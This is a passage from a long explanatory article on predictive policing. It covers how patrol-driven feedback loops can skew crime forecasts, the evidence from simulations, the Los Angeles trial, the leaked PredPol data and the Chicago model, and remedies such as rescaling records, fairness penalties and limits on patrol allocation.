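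The result is correct, but two of the paper's tests weaken the case against the model. When patrols added no records, the model treated the random crimes as background and showed no hot spots. When the ordinary recording rate was high and patrols raised it only slightly, the cells did not separate either. So the loop came from patrols adding records, and the model contributed by directing patrols to chance fluctuations. KDE or a simple count of recent crimes could do the same.

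The random city also had far more crime than a real one. In one version, each cell averaged ten crimes a day, thousands of times the recorded rate in an average Maidstone cell. When Chapman and colleagues used realistic numbers, the loop was weaker, but the forecasts had little relation to actual crime because there was so little data. They call those results inconclusive.

### 300 simulated days in Baltimore

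A link between patrols and records is enough to create a loop, but models may still differ in how fast they react to it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's published model with two versions of KDE, one using the past month of crimes and the other the past year. The study started from real crime records for Baltimore, Maryland, and simulated 300 days of patrols from 1 January 2019.

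Each day the model divided the officers among the neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. Detected crimes went into the data for the next day. Semsar and colleagues ran the model 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a 40% reporting rate or no reports.

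They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected, and fairness in two main ways. One was the gap between Black and White neighbourhoods (classified by their largest racial group) in their share of police relative to their share of crime. The other was how unevenly police were distributed among all neighbourhoods.

| Result | PredPol | One-year KDE | One-month KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
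| Settings with the highest average accuracy | 7 of 8 | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Settings with the fairest spread between neighbourhoods | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | none |
| Settings where that spread became less fair over time | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

PredPol also had the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six settings. Its lead faded, though, and by the last day the one-year KDE was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. Some of the differences are small. In further runs with other reporting rates, PredPol detected about 5% more crime than the one-year KDE and 28% more than the one-month KDE. Its spread between neighbourhoods was practically the same as the one-year KDE's.

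In those runs, PredPol's spread worsened about twice as fast as the one-year KDE's and about as fast as the one-month KDE's. PredPol gives recent crimes extra weight, while the one-year KDE weights a whole year's crimes equally, so this result is consistent with the urn model, in which forgetting old records speeds up the drift. Which method's racial gap changed fastest depended on the reporting rate.

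The direction of the racial skew varied with the type of crime. With data on aggravated assaults only, PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings, and across the methods, nine of the ten neighbourhoods most often over-policed were Black. With data on all crimes, PredPol's patrols moved towards White neighbourhoods, and Mount Vernon and Canton were among those it most often over-policed. Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most simulations. Semsar and colleagues found that, among the worst-affected neighbourhoods, White areas accounted for a much larger share of total crime than of assaults, which probably explains some of the change.

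The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so it counts a neighbourhood as over-policed when its share of officers exceeds its share of recorded crime. If the database already exaggerates crime in Black neighbourhoods, patrols that match it count as fair. The study therefore measures the bias that a feedback loop adds, but not any bias already in the database.

The simulation also assumes the same reporting rate everywhere, which rules out the effect that moved hot spots in Bogotá. But its feedback loop is probably much stronger than a real one, because it assumes that patrols don't deter any crime and that officers detect half or more of the crimes around them, including burglaries and thefts that real officers rarely see.

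*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) also used Baltimore records, from 2017 to 2019, along with Chicago records from 2022. A neural network learned where each month's crimes had happened and placed 60 officers in a similar pattern. An officer within 700 feet of a crime had an 85% chance of detecting it. A comparison version relied on calls from residents, and each crime had a 52.1% chance of being reported.

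In the version with officers, the average ratio of the detection rate for Black residents to that for White residents was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. The 2019 figure comes from dividing by detection rates near zero; the average difference between the two rates that year was only 1.6 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives the 2019 ratio as 0.084 and as 0.513, either of which would mean that officers detected crime against Black residents at a lower rate than crime against White residents. In the version with residents' calls, the yearly ratios for Baltimore stayed between 0.61 and 0.72.

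Barman and Barman's simulation contains no runaway loop, although they present its results as evidence that the loop occurs in real city data and that calls from the public partly correct it. The network trained each month on all of that month's crimes, so what officers detected never affected the next forecast. They leave feedback over several rounds to future work. The calls are also stable partly because the simulation gave every crime the same chance of being reported, wherever it happened. Barman and Barman agree with Semsar and colleagues that the direction of the skew can change with the data, but neither study provides good evidence about how strong a loop would be in practice.

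### What makes a loop strong or weak

A small calculation separates the effect of discovered incidents from that of unequal reporting. Suppose that two areas have the same actual crime, and that each year a force shares out its patrols according to the previous year's records. Let s be the share of all records that officers discover. Then

next year's patrol share in A = s × this year's patrol share + (1 − s) × A's share of reports

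An initial skew in patrols persists only where patrols supply most of the crime records. Suppose area A starts with 80% of patrols for historical reasons, and victims in both areas report equal numbers of crimes. If officers discover 6% of recorded crimes, A's share of patrols drops to 52% after one year. If they discover 95%, as they might for drug possession, it drops to 78.5% after one year and 73% after five. If they discover everything, it stays at 80%.

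The same formula shows why victims' reports do not fully solve the problem. If A's residents make 60% of the reports because they call the police more readily, A's share of patrols settles at 60% for any value of s below 1. Relying on reports removes the effect of past patrols, but patrols then depend on who calls.

Several other conditions affect the strength of a loop. Real differences in crime strengthen it, as in the urn with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and so does sending every patrol to the top-ranked cells. Searching more people in flagged cells than elsewhere also strengthens it, because the forecast then raises the discovery rate as well as the number of visits. A long training period slows the loop. Heavy patrol also slows it, up to a point, because an extra officer on a street that already has three finds little that the others would have missed.

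Deterrence works in the opposite direction. If patrols in a cell cut its burglaries from ten a month to eight, victims report fewer, the forecast drops and the officers move elsewhere. But the records make the cell look safer than it would be without patrols, and burglaries may return once the officers have left.

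## What has happened where police have used crime forecasts?

Simulations show how a forecast could skew policing, but we need records of real forecasts, patrols and arrests to find out whether one has. Few of these records have become public. The two most useful sets come from the Los Angeles trial and from an unsecured server that belonged to PredPol.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Officers in three Los Angeles divisions worked from the model's map on some days and an analyst's map on others, and a random draw decided which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, went back to those days and counted every arrest, for any offence. These are their totals for Black, Latino and white people:

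| Division | Arrests, analyst's map | Arrests, model's map | Black or Latino share, analyst's map | Black or Latino share, model's map | Arrests in flagged cells, analyst's map | Arrests in flagged cells, model's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 1,092 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 1,531 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 2,702 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 |

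Officers in North Hollywood used the analyst's map on 82 days and the model's on 70, so the researchers scaled up the model's figures there to match.

Across the three divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost the same on both kinds of day, and chance could easily produce the difference (p = 0.70). In Southwest, however, arrests of white people fell from 110 to 73, while arrests of Black and Latino people fell by only 4%. A simple test gives a probability of about 1.5% that chance would produce so large a shift. This is weak evidence, because checking three divisions makes it more likely that one will show a gap by chance, but the shift is not visible in the combined test.

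Arrests inside the flagged cells nearly doubled, from 169 with the analysts' maps to 326 with the model's. Police made 100 more arrests of Black people, 45 more of Latino people and 12 more of white people. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's greater accuracy, since its cells also had about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per 100 crimes were 9.9 in the analysts' cells and 8.9 in the model's. Dividing by crimes is reasonable if victims reported them, but it understates the extra enforcement if officers discovered some of them on patrol.

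The trial data would have allowed a more direct check, because the software and the analyst each drew up a map every day, whichever one officers received. The researchers could have counted arrests in the model's cells on days when officers had the analyst's map. The paper does not report this count, which would help to show whether patrols led to more arrests in those cells or whether the model had picked places where police already made many.

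The division totals could also miss a real effect, because the flagged cells accounted for only 6% of arrests on the model's days. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and about 1.6% end in an arrest. If the model's map led to more stops and searches but no more arrests, these data would not show it. Brantingham and colleagues think this is unlikely but could not rule it out.

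The analysts and the model worked from the same crime records, so comparing analyst days with model days cannot detect a bias that both maps share. If those records overstate crime in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, officers go there on both kinds of day, and the arrests are equally skewed. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether the arrests were fair. The trial also could not detect a feedback loop, because officers used both maps in the same streets, and whatever they recorded on one kind of day went into the forecasts for the other. The model used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually discover. The researchers warn against expecting the same result from data on arrests or discretionary offences.

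The Markup points out that the study came from PredPol's founders. Its claim that the software was no worse than the analysts is modest, and the data mostly support it.

### The leaked forecasts

PredPol's forecasts for dozens of police agencies were in cloud storage that anyone could open without a password. Journalists from The Markup and Gizmodo downloaded 7.8 million forecasts for 70 jurisdictions in June 2020 and January 2021. They kept the data for 38 American agencies with at least six months of forecasts, more than 5.9 million in total. Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues calculated in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* that the software could have directed patrols around more than one in 33 US residents between 2018 and 2021.

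Each forecast covered a square 500 feet wide. The journalists matched the squares to census block groups, areas of 600 to 3,000 people, and picked out the 5% of block groups in each jurisdiction with the most forecasts and the 5% with the fewest. Then they compared the residents of each set with those of the whole jurisdiction. The table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where a group of residents made up a larger share of the population in those block groups than overall.

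| Residents | Areas with the most forecasts | Areas with the fewest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

If the forecasts had no connection with race, each number would be near 19. The 21 for Latino residents in the most-targeted areas is close to that, and a figure as far from 19 as the 25 for Black residents would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. The figures for white residents are much too far from 19 to be due to chance. Households earning less than $45,000 were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. Across all block groups, the links were fairly weak, with a median correlation between the number of forecasts and the population share of −0.26 for white residents, 0.16 for Black residents and 0.27 for low-income households.

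A block group covers dozens of blocks, so its residents may differ from the people in the flagged square. The journalists checked for this with older census data for 135 block groups whose population had changed little. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a larger Black or Latino share than the typical block in the group. In a few places the error was probably in the opposite direction. Many forecasts for Farmers Branch, Texas, fell on car parks and shopping centres in affluent white areas, and the analysis counted them as targeting the people who lived nearby.

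Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said the files included "zombie reports", forecasts the company kept generating for its own tests after at least 20 departments had stopped using the software. The journalists had already asked the agencies when they used the software and deleted forecasts from outside those dates. MacDonald also said that police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate forecasts. That may explain the most extreme case in the data, a public housing complex where the software predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there over the same period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The gap is large, even allowing for the fact that arrests are a poor measure of assaults.

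MacDonald's main objection was that the software has no information about residents, and that some areas got more forecasts because people there reported more crime. The leaked data cannot settle this. The Markup compared forecasts with population, not with crime, so its results show who lived in the areas with forecasts but not whether there were too many forecasts for the amount of crime. Lum and Isaac could examine that question in Oakland because they had a survey of drug use to compare with police records, but nobody has an equivalent map of burglary for the 38 jurisdictions The Markup studied.

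The company had earlier defended itself by saying that it left out drug offences. The leak weakened that defence by showing that police in Piscataway, New Jersey, had received nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offences. MacDonald replied that the company advises agencies against forecasting these offences when it sets them up, but that agencies make their own decisions.

One of the founders had also led a study, published in 2018, estimating that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to shrink the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". He was treating patrols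 as a service to residents, while critics consider them a burden. Whether they are a service or a burden depends on what officers do when they arrive.

To find out, the journalists sent more than 100 requests for public records, and 11 departments supplied usable arrest data. Arrest rates in the flagged areas were about the same on days with a forecast as on days without one. The block groups with the most forecasts had more arrests per resident than the rest of their jurisdictions, nearly seven times as many in Salisbury. These results suggest that the software pointed to places where police were already making arrests and did not change how many they made there. The doubling of arrests in Los Angeles is consistent with this, because that figure came from comparing different cells, not the same cells with and without a forecast.

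A simpler explanation for the lack of any effect on arrests or burglaries is that officers may have ignored the forecasts. Plainfield's logs show a response to fewer than 2% of them, though the logs may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers had spent less than a minute in most of the flagged locations.

### Chicago's missing arrests

In 2022 Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a crime forecasting model and used it to examine the police. The model divides the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across and learns which past events in each tile help predict crime in the others. It forecasts violent and property crime about a week ahead and models arrests separately.

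The team then raised the rate of violent or property crime in the model by 10%. Predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones, for an average drop of about 30% across the city. The researchers suggest that police have limited resources and move them towards richer areas when crime goes up. The drop is surprisingly large for a 10% rise in crime, and the simulation may not reflect how a real police force would react.

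They also tested the idea without the model, using the rise in crime every summer. Between 2014 and 2017, recorded crime grew by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor areas from February to June and August. Arrests per crime rose in the rich areas relative to the city average and fell elsewhere. Daily figures showed a similar pattern, as a rise in arrests in a wealthy area tended to precede a fall the next day in neighboring poorer areas.

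These direct checks are the stronger part of the evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that they had no data on where officers were. The mix of crimes could also affect arrest rates. Summer brings crowds and shoppers to the wealthy areas around downtown, and shoplifting often ends in an arrest because store staff have already caught the suspect. If summer violence in poorer areas happens mostly among strangers or in front of reluctant witnesses, arrests per crime would fall there even if no officers moved. In seven other cities, the team had no arrest data. They inferred the same bias because a simulated rise in crime led to fewer recorded crimes in poor areas, which is much less direct evidence than observing police behaviour.

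Critics of forecasts such as PredPol usually argue that police records exaggerate crime in poor areas because police spend so much time there. The Chicago results suggest nearly the opposite problem, that police respond less in those areas when crime rises. Both can be true if officers search many people for drugs but are slow to follow up burglaries.

The model's accuracy is also disputed. The roughly 90% accuracy that the university announced for predicting crime a week in advance is the AUC, not the share of warnings that come true. That share is 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime in Chicago, even though a crime within a day of the predicted date counts as a hit. The team also reported beating the best entries in the Portland contest on 119 of 120 scores. In Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Predict Crime a Week in Advance* (2022), the economist Gary Smith objects that the contestants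 had to forecast crimes that had not happened yet, whereas the Chicago team made its predictions five years after the contest ended. Nobody outside the team can know how often they adjusted the model to fit the past. The objection is sound for the contest comparison, but it does not affect the summer arrest figures, which need no forecast.

The developers wanted the model to serve as a check on the police. In a University of Chicago announcement, Chattopadhyay called it a "digital twin of urban environments" for testing what would happen if enforcement changed. The essay *Watching the Watchers*, published alongside the research, presents the model as a way to audit the state, but concedes that heavy policing of an area can make its crime rate look higher than it is. The team tried to limit this distortion by leaving out drug offences. In *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, the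 sociologist Papachristos (2022) warned that people could misuse such findings and do more harm than good.

Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom*, found that people interpreted the same finding of bias in opposite ways. They interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area: seven from community organisations, six researchers and five from the public sector. Several researchers and police officers took the bias as a reason to send more patrols to poor neighbourhoods. One officer denied that there was any bias, saying that police go where "the data says that's where we need to be". Many of the community workers saw the bias as a symptom of racism and disinvestment, and wanted money for those neighbourhoods instead of patrols or software. One researcher doubted that people needed an algorithm to learn that police treat rich and poor areas differently.

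Ziosi and Pruss interviewed only 18 people, 29% of those they approached, and just eight of the 18 knew the algorithm well or had worked on it. The interviews therefore cannot show how common each view is in Chicago, but they do show that measuring a bias does not determine what to do about it. One of the developers did not want police to use the model to allocate patrols, though police officers told the researchers that they would like to acquire it. The code is open, so the developers may not be able to stop them. No police force had adopted the model when the study appeared in 2024.

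### Why police forces stopped

Police forces often adopted forecasting software after encouraging early figures. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* describes how Atlanta police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% in one and 9% in the other while it rose elsewhere, and the department extended the software to the whole city. Two zones are too few to separate the software's effect from ordinary fluctuations or regression to the mean.

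Of the 38 agencies in The Markup's data, 20 had stopped using PredPol before the end of September 2020. Eleven of them stopped that year, when the pandemic strained city budgets and the murder of George Floyd brought protests against the police. The journalists asked all the agencies for comment, and 11 of the 13 that answered said they no longer used the software.

Most of the reasons they gave concerned usefulness. Thomas Mosier, the police chief in Piscataway, called it "a useless tool". Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, had never passed the forecasts to individual officers, and they did not want to pay for a system that told them about a shoplifting problem they already knew they had. Officers in Shreveport had made much the same complaint about their own department's maps. Two agencies still used the software. The sheriff's office in Boone County, Indiana, looked at it for a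 general picture of crime, and police in Decatur, Georgia, liked it and used it alongside officers' own knowledge to plan patrols. Only the police in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities. Agencies embarrassed by the software may have been less likely to reply, so these answers probably understate the influence of public criticism.

The Los Angeles police, the department most closely associated with PredPol, stopped using it in April 2020. Michel Moore, the chief at the time, blamed its cost during the pandemic. Santa Cruz, California, an early test site, stopped using the software in 2017 and banned such tools in 2020. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and its engineers were hired by SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors. In Germany, the state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using Precobs, a program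 that forecasts near-repeat burglaries, in 2019. An evaluation there had found that any effect on burglary was probably moderate.

Police forces can keep sending officers to places with many recorded crimes after they end a contract for forecasting software. Most of these forces still have analysts and crime maps, which draw on the same records as the software did.

### Britain's national crime map

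The British government is moving in the other direction. Amnesty International called for a ban on predictive policing in February 2025, after counting 32 UK forces that had used forecasting or profiling tools for places and 11 that had used tools to score individuals. It argued that both kinds repeat the racial bias in police records. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. Amnesty's count covers tools ranging from ordinary hot-spot mapping to risk scores for named people, so it is a poor guide to how many forces rely on software like PredPol's.

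Six months later, on 15 August 2025, ministers announced a real-time, interactive crime map of England and Wales that would "detect, track and predict" knife crime and spot early signs of antisocial behaviour. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* put the first investment at £4 million, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a working system by 2030. On 14 April 2026, Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* set out the second phase. The map will now show concentrations of knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and antisocial behaviour at street level. The £50 million covers five research programmes, including the map. The April announcement has no results from the prototypes, which were due that month.

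The government wants to go well beyond police incident records and combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, from the national research funding agency UKRI, adds data from health, education and online platforms. UKRI has commissioned four initial projects, which include mapping hot spots, analysing offender networks and studying how online behaviour influences street violence.

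Hospital data could reduce the map's bias by revealing assaults that victims never reported, which matters a great deal for violence against women and attacks on teenagers. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, note that police, hospital and ambulance records together can identify lasting hot spots of violence. Data on known offenders could make the bias worse, because police know most about the people they have already stopped and arrested. Using such data would also make forecasting places more like scoring people, since the map could mark a street as high-risk because of who lives there.

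None of the three announcements describes a test for bias or a way to check the forecasts against crime that police did not record, though the first quotes a charity, St Giles, warning that certain communities risk being "unfairly profiled". The second phase includes local pilots, shaped with communities, that aim to cut targeted crime by 30%, starting with knife crime. That is more than the 25% reduction in serious violence that extra patrols achieved in Pittsburgh. The pilots will need comparison streets to show that they have achieved the 30% cut.

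People who know the subject seem willing to accept hot-spot maps under certain conditions. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to rate 13 uses of AI in policing. All three groups that considered hot-spot mapping rated it medium risk, meaning it should be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that considered risk scores for individuals rejected them. The participants did not reject the maps even though they were probably more alert to bias than most officers, since the organisers had recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities.

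Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a force had carried out the checks. Police forces, unlike central government departments, do not have to publish records of how they use algorithmic tools, and by 2025 Jorgensen and colleagues had found only two such records from forces.

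## What can be done about biased records?

A police force can correct its records before training a model on them, change the model, or change how officers use its forecasts. Lawmakers can regulate or ban the software. Most of these remedies require information that police records do not contain, such as how many victims never reported the crime.

### Correcting the data

The simplest correction is to leave out offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. The force only needs to know how each type of offence usually reaches the database. Leaving these offences out removes most of the feedback from patrols to forecasts, but it doesn't correct for crimes that victims don't report. It also discards residents' complaints about drug dealing, which may be what they most want the police to deal with. If the database shows who reported each incident, a force can keep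 those complaints and drop only what officers found. The urn correction randomly drops only some of the officers' discoveries, but it requires a reliable log of where officers have been.

Rescaling deals with unequal reporting. The analyst divides the recorded incidents in each area by a reporting rate from a victim survey. If police record every report, the estimate is

$$\hat A=\frac{R}{\hat r}=A\times\frac{r}{\hat r}$$

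where r is the true reporting rate and r̂ is the rate the analyst assumes. Any error in the assumed rate therefore passes straight into the estimate. In the earlier example, Riverside had 150 burglaries, a reporting rate of 30% and 45 records, while Hilltop had 100 burglaries.

| Assumed reporting rate in Riverside | Estimated burglaries |
|---|---|
| 20% | 225 |
| 25% | 180 |
| 30% (correct) | 150 |
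| 40% | 113 |
| 50% | 90 |

If the assumed rate for Riverside is above 45%, Riverside again looks safer than Hilltop, as it did before the correction. Errors do less harm when they are proportionally the same everywhere. For example, assuming 80% for Hilltop and 40% for Riverside gives estimates of 75 and 113, which are too low but in the right order.

Local surveys rarely measure the reporting rate precisely enough to correct police counts. Suppose interviewers find 20 burglary victims in Riverside, of whom six called the police. The 95% interval for the reporting rate runs from about 15% to 52%, so the corrected count could be anywhere from 87 to 310. If 3% of homes have had a burglary, finding 20 victims takes about 670 interviews in one district. A force with money for only a few surveys could use a method like the one Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues applied to Mexico City to choose the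 districts, but that method cannot estimate the reporting rate.

Rescaling also magnifies random variation in reporting. At a 30% reporting rate, each report counts as 3.3 burglaries, while a cell where nobody happened to call stays at zero. This is partly why the correction often picked the wrong cells in the Bogotá simulation.

Small errors in the records may not need correcting. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation in which Brantingham added or removed between 2% and 20% of crimes to imitate officers who exaggerate or play down what they record. Extra crimes noticeably changed the fitted model once they reached 10%, but missing crimes mattered only when there were many of them. Differences in reporting can be far larger than these errors, as they were between Bogotá's districts.

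Even a perfect correction may not be welcome. It sends more officers to places where few people call the police, and some residents there may not call because they distrust the police.

### Penalising unequal patrols

Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, changed the self-exciting model so that it balances accuracy against equal patrols. For each racial group m, they calculated p, the share of the group's residents who live in a flagged cell on an average day. They then added up the squared differences between groups:

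$$F=\sum_{m>m'}(p_m-p_{m'})^2$$

The usual model picks the settings with the highest log-likelihood, which measures how well they fit past crimes. The new model subtracts a penalty for unfairness and picks the settings with the highest value of log-likelihood − χF, where χ sets how much fairness counts.

Suppose a city has 10,000 white and 5,000 Black residents, and on an average day 200 white and 300 Black residents live in flagged cells. Then p is 2% for white residents and 6% for Black residents, and F is 0.04², or 0.0016. Mohler and colleagues set χ to 100 million, which makes the penalty 160,000. If the gap shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, the penalty falls to 100. With a χ this large, the software will narrow the gap even if the fit to the crime data becomes much worse.

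The model can close the gap because its background rate depends on the number of white, Black and Hispanic residents around each cell, as well as on past crime. Changing the weights on those numbers moves the hot spots. The remedy therefore requires the software to use data on the racial make-up of each area, which PredPol said its product did not have.

They fitted the ordinary and fairer models to Indianapolis records for 2012 and tested them on 2013, flagging 50 300-metre cells a day for each of four crimes. The fairer model mostly removed the gaps in patrol between groups, though for aggravated assault and burglary Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more patrol than white residents. Its PAI was only 29% to 77% of the ordinary model's, but still ranged from 6 to more than 15, far better than random patrol.

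The patrols in this test were hypothetical, and F reflects only where people live. Many of the fairer model's hot spots moved downtown, where a patrol may mostly meet visitors. In principle, the software could bring F to zero by flagging only cells with no residents, such as industrial estates. Wheeler's *New paper* describes a similar real case from a contest to predict reoffending, in which Wheeler and a colleague met the fairness rule by shifting their predictions until nobody counted as high risk.

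The researchers, two of whom had co-founded PredPol, warn that their own penalty takes patrols away from people who need them if minority neighbourhoods have more recorded crime because more of their residents are victims.

More recently, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, added a similar penalty to a logistic regression that estimates an individual's risk.

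### Learning the reporting rate

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024) describes a neural network that accounts for unreported crime. One branch predicts the actual number of crimes in a census tract the next day from past crimes and people's movements. A second branch predicts the tract's reporting rate from census data, such as poverty and unemployment for property crime. In training, the software multiplies the two predictions and adjusts both branches to match the product to recorded crime. The forecast uses only the first branch and flags every tract with more predicted crime than the city average.

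The researchers compared it with the same network without the reporting branch, using 2020 data from four cities. F1 combines precision and recall in one score from 0 to 1.

| City | Property crime, ordinary F1 | Property crime, corrected F1 | Violent crime, ordinary F1 | Violent crime, corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.576 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.151 |
| Baltimore | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.366 |
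| Chicago | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| Minneapolis | 0.543 | 0.444 | 0.331 | 0.287 |

The comparisons covered four measures of fairness and three minority groups in each city. The gap between the minority group and white residents shrank by at least 5% in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% of those for violent crime.

These results cannot show whether the corrected forecasts are closer to actual crime, because the F1 scores compare them with recorded crime. If the network flags a tract with many unreported burglaries, the flag counts as a mistake. A lower score might mean that the correction works or that it has made the forecasts worse.

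A more basic difficulty is that the records reflect only the product of crime and reporting, which can be the same in very different places. The network can distinguish these places only because its designers decided which variables affect crime and which affect reporting. They put poverty in the reporting branch, but it may also affect crime. If it does, the network will attribute some real differences in crime to reporting.

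### Equal patrols or patrols in proportion to crime

Mohler and colleagues aimed for the same amount of patrol per resident in every group. Others want patrols in proportion to crime. Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, with 100 burglaries in the first and 300 in the second, and the force has 40 hours of patrol a day. Equal patrol per resident means 20 hours each, which gives the second district a third as much patrol per burglary as the first. Patrol in proportion to burglary means 10 hours for the first district and 30 for the second, which gives the second district's residents three times as much patrol. The force can meet both goals only if the districts have the same burglary rate.

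Better data would not remove this conflict. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that if two groups differ in how often the predicted event happens, even a program that never makes a mistake will flag them at different rates. Their examples mostly concern scores for individuals, but the arithmetic is the same for places.

The same software can be judged fair by one goal and unfair by another. In Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore simulation, when kernel density estimation (KDE) used a year of crimes, the gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police relative to crime widened over time in six of the eight settings. The gap in their share of police, unadjusted for crime, widened in only two.

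The better goal depends partly on why the records differ. If one district has more recorded crime because officers search more people there, equal patrol per resident is probably closer to what a complete count would justify. If the district has more victims, patrol in proportion to crime is probably closer. The choice also depends on whether residents experience patrols as a service or a burden.

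### Limiting unequal allocation

A force can also leave the forecast alone and put a limit on how it chooses patrols. Wheeler (2020), in *Allocating Police Resources While Limiting Racial Inequality*, uses a linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under fixed limits. It can be written as

$$\max\sum_i c_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=k,\quad \sum_i m_i x_i\le L\sum_i s_i x_i$$

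where x is 1 if the force chooses area i and 0 if not, c is the predicted number of crimes, s is the expected number of police stops and m is the expected number of stops of people from minorities. The force picks k areas, and L is the highest share of minority stops it will accept.

Suppose a force has to pick two of these areas, expects equal numbers of stops in each, and sets L at 80%.

| Area | Predicted crimes | Minority share of stops |
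|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90% |
| B | 29 | 95% |
| C | 28 | 50% |

Without the limit it would choose A and B, with 59 predicted crimes and a minority share of 92.5%. The limit makes it choose A and C instead, which lowers the minority share to 70% and the number of predicted crimes by one, to 58. If C had only 3 predicted crimes, the same limit would reduce the total by 26.

In New York the trade-off was closer to the second case. Wheeler's *New preprint* (2018) summarises a test on 12 years of violent crime in cells 500 metres wide. About 90% of the people whom New York police stop are from minorities, compared with about 70% of the city's population. In all but one of the 20 most violent cells, the minority share of stops was above 95%. Capping that share at 80% produced hot spots with only about 55% as much crime as those chosen without the cap. Wheeler therefore suggests a more modest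 target, in which a force promises that a new strategy will not worsen the existing disparity.

Wheeler calls the usual argument about biased crime data "a bit of a red herring", because a perfect count of crimes would still put many hot spots in minority neighbourhoods. That is a good reason to limit disparities directly, but the method still needs a forecast of crime, which comes from the same records, and a forecast of stops, which reflects how officers have behaved so far. A force could also meet the limit by stopping fewer people in the hot spots without moving any patrols. Officers made only a handful of arrests in the Pittsburgh trial, which shows that patrols need not lead to much enforcement.

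The limit covers only planned patrols. In *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, the law professor Elizabeth Joh described an officer who keeps returning to an area after seeing several forecasts for it, even on days when the software has not flagged it.

### Sending something other than a patrol

A police force or city can respond to a hot spot without sending officers. At the same workshop, Nancy La Vigne described an example from Newark, where maps from risk terrain modelling showed gun violence clustering around bodegas (small corner shops). Residents interviewed the owners and customers, and after several discussions the project put up lighting. Some violent crimes then fell, including in some areas with bodegas. La Vigne gave no comparison with similar streets without new lighting, so regression to the mean could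 explain some of the fall.

Lighting a street does not lead police to discover more incidents, so it cannot start a feedback loop. Wrongly flagging a street also does less harm, because its residents get a street light instead of a series of searches. But a forecast does not show why crime happens at a place, so someone has to find out, and lights will do little to prevent fights between people who live together. Better services can also move crime elsewhere, as the Bogotá street experiment suggested.

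People who worry about bias seem to like this approach. In the British workshop that Jorgensen and colleagues ran, most objections to hot-spot mapping were about arrest data and the aim of making more arrests. Participants were more hopeful about maps that several agencies could use together to plan services.

### Simulating before buying

A city can simulate a system before it buys one. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) ran such a simulation with the synthetic crimes that Akpinar and colleagues had created for Bogotá. In the simulation, the software flagged 50 cells a day, officers discovered more crime in and near those cells than elsewhere, and the discoveries went into the next forecast. The study repeated this with 105 combinations of assumptions, such as how much crime officers find in each kind of place. Its unfairness score measures how much districts differ in the number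 of hot spots they get relative to the right number. On average, the score rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end.

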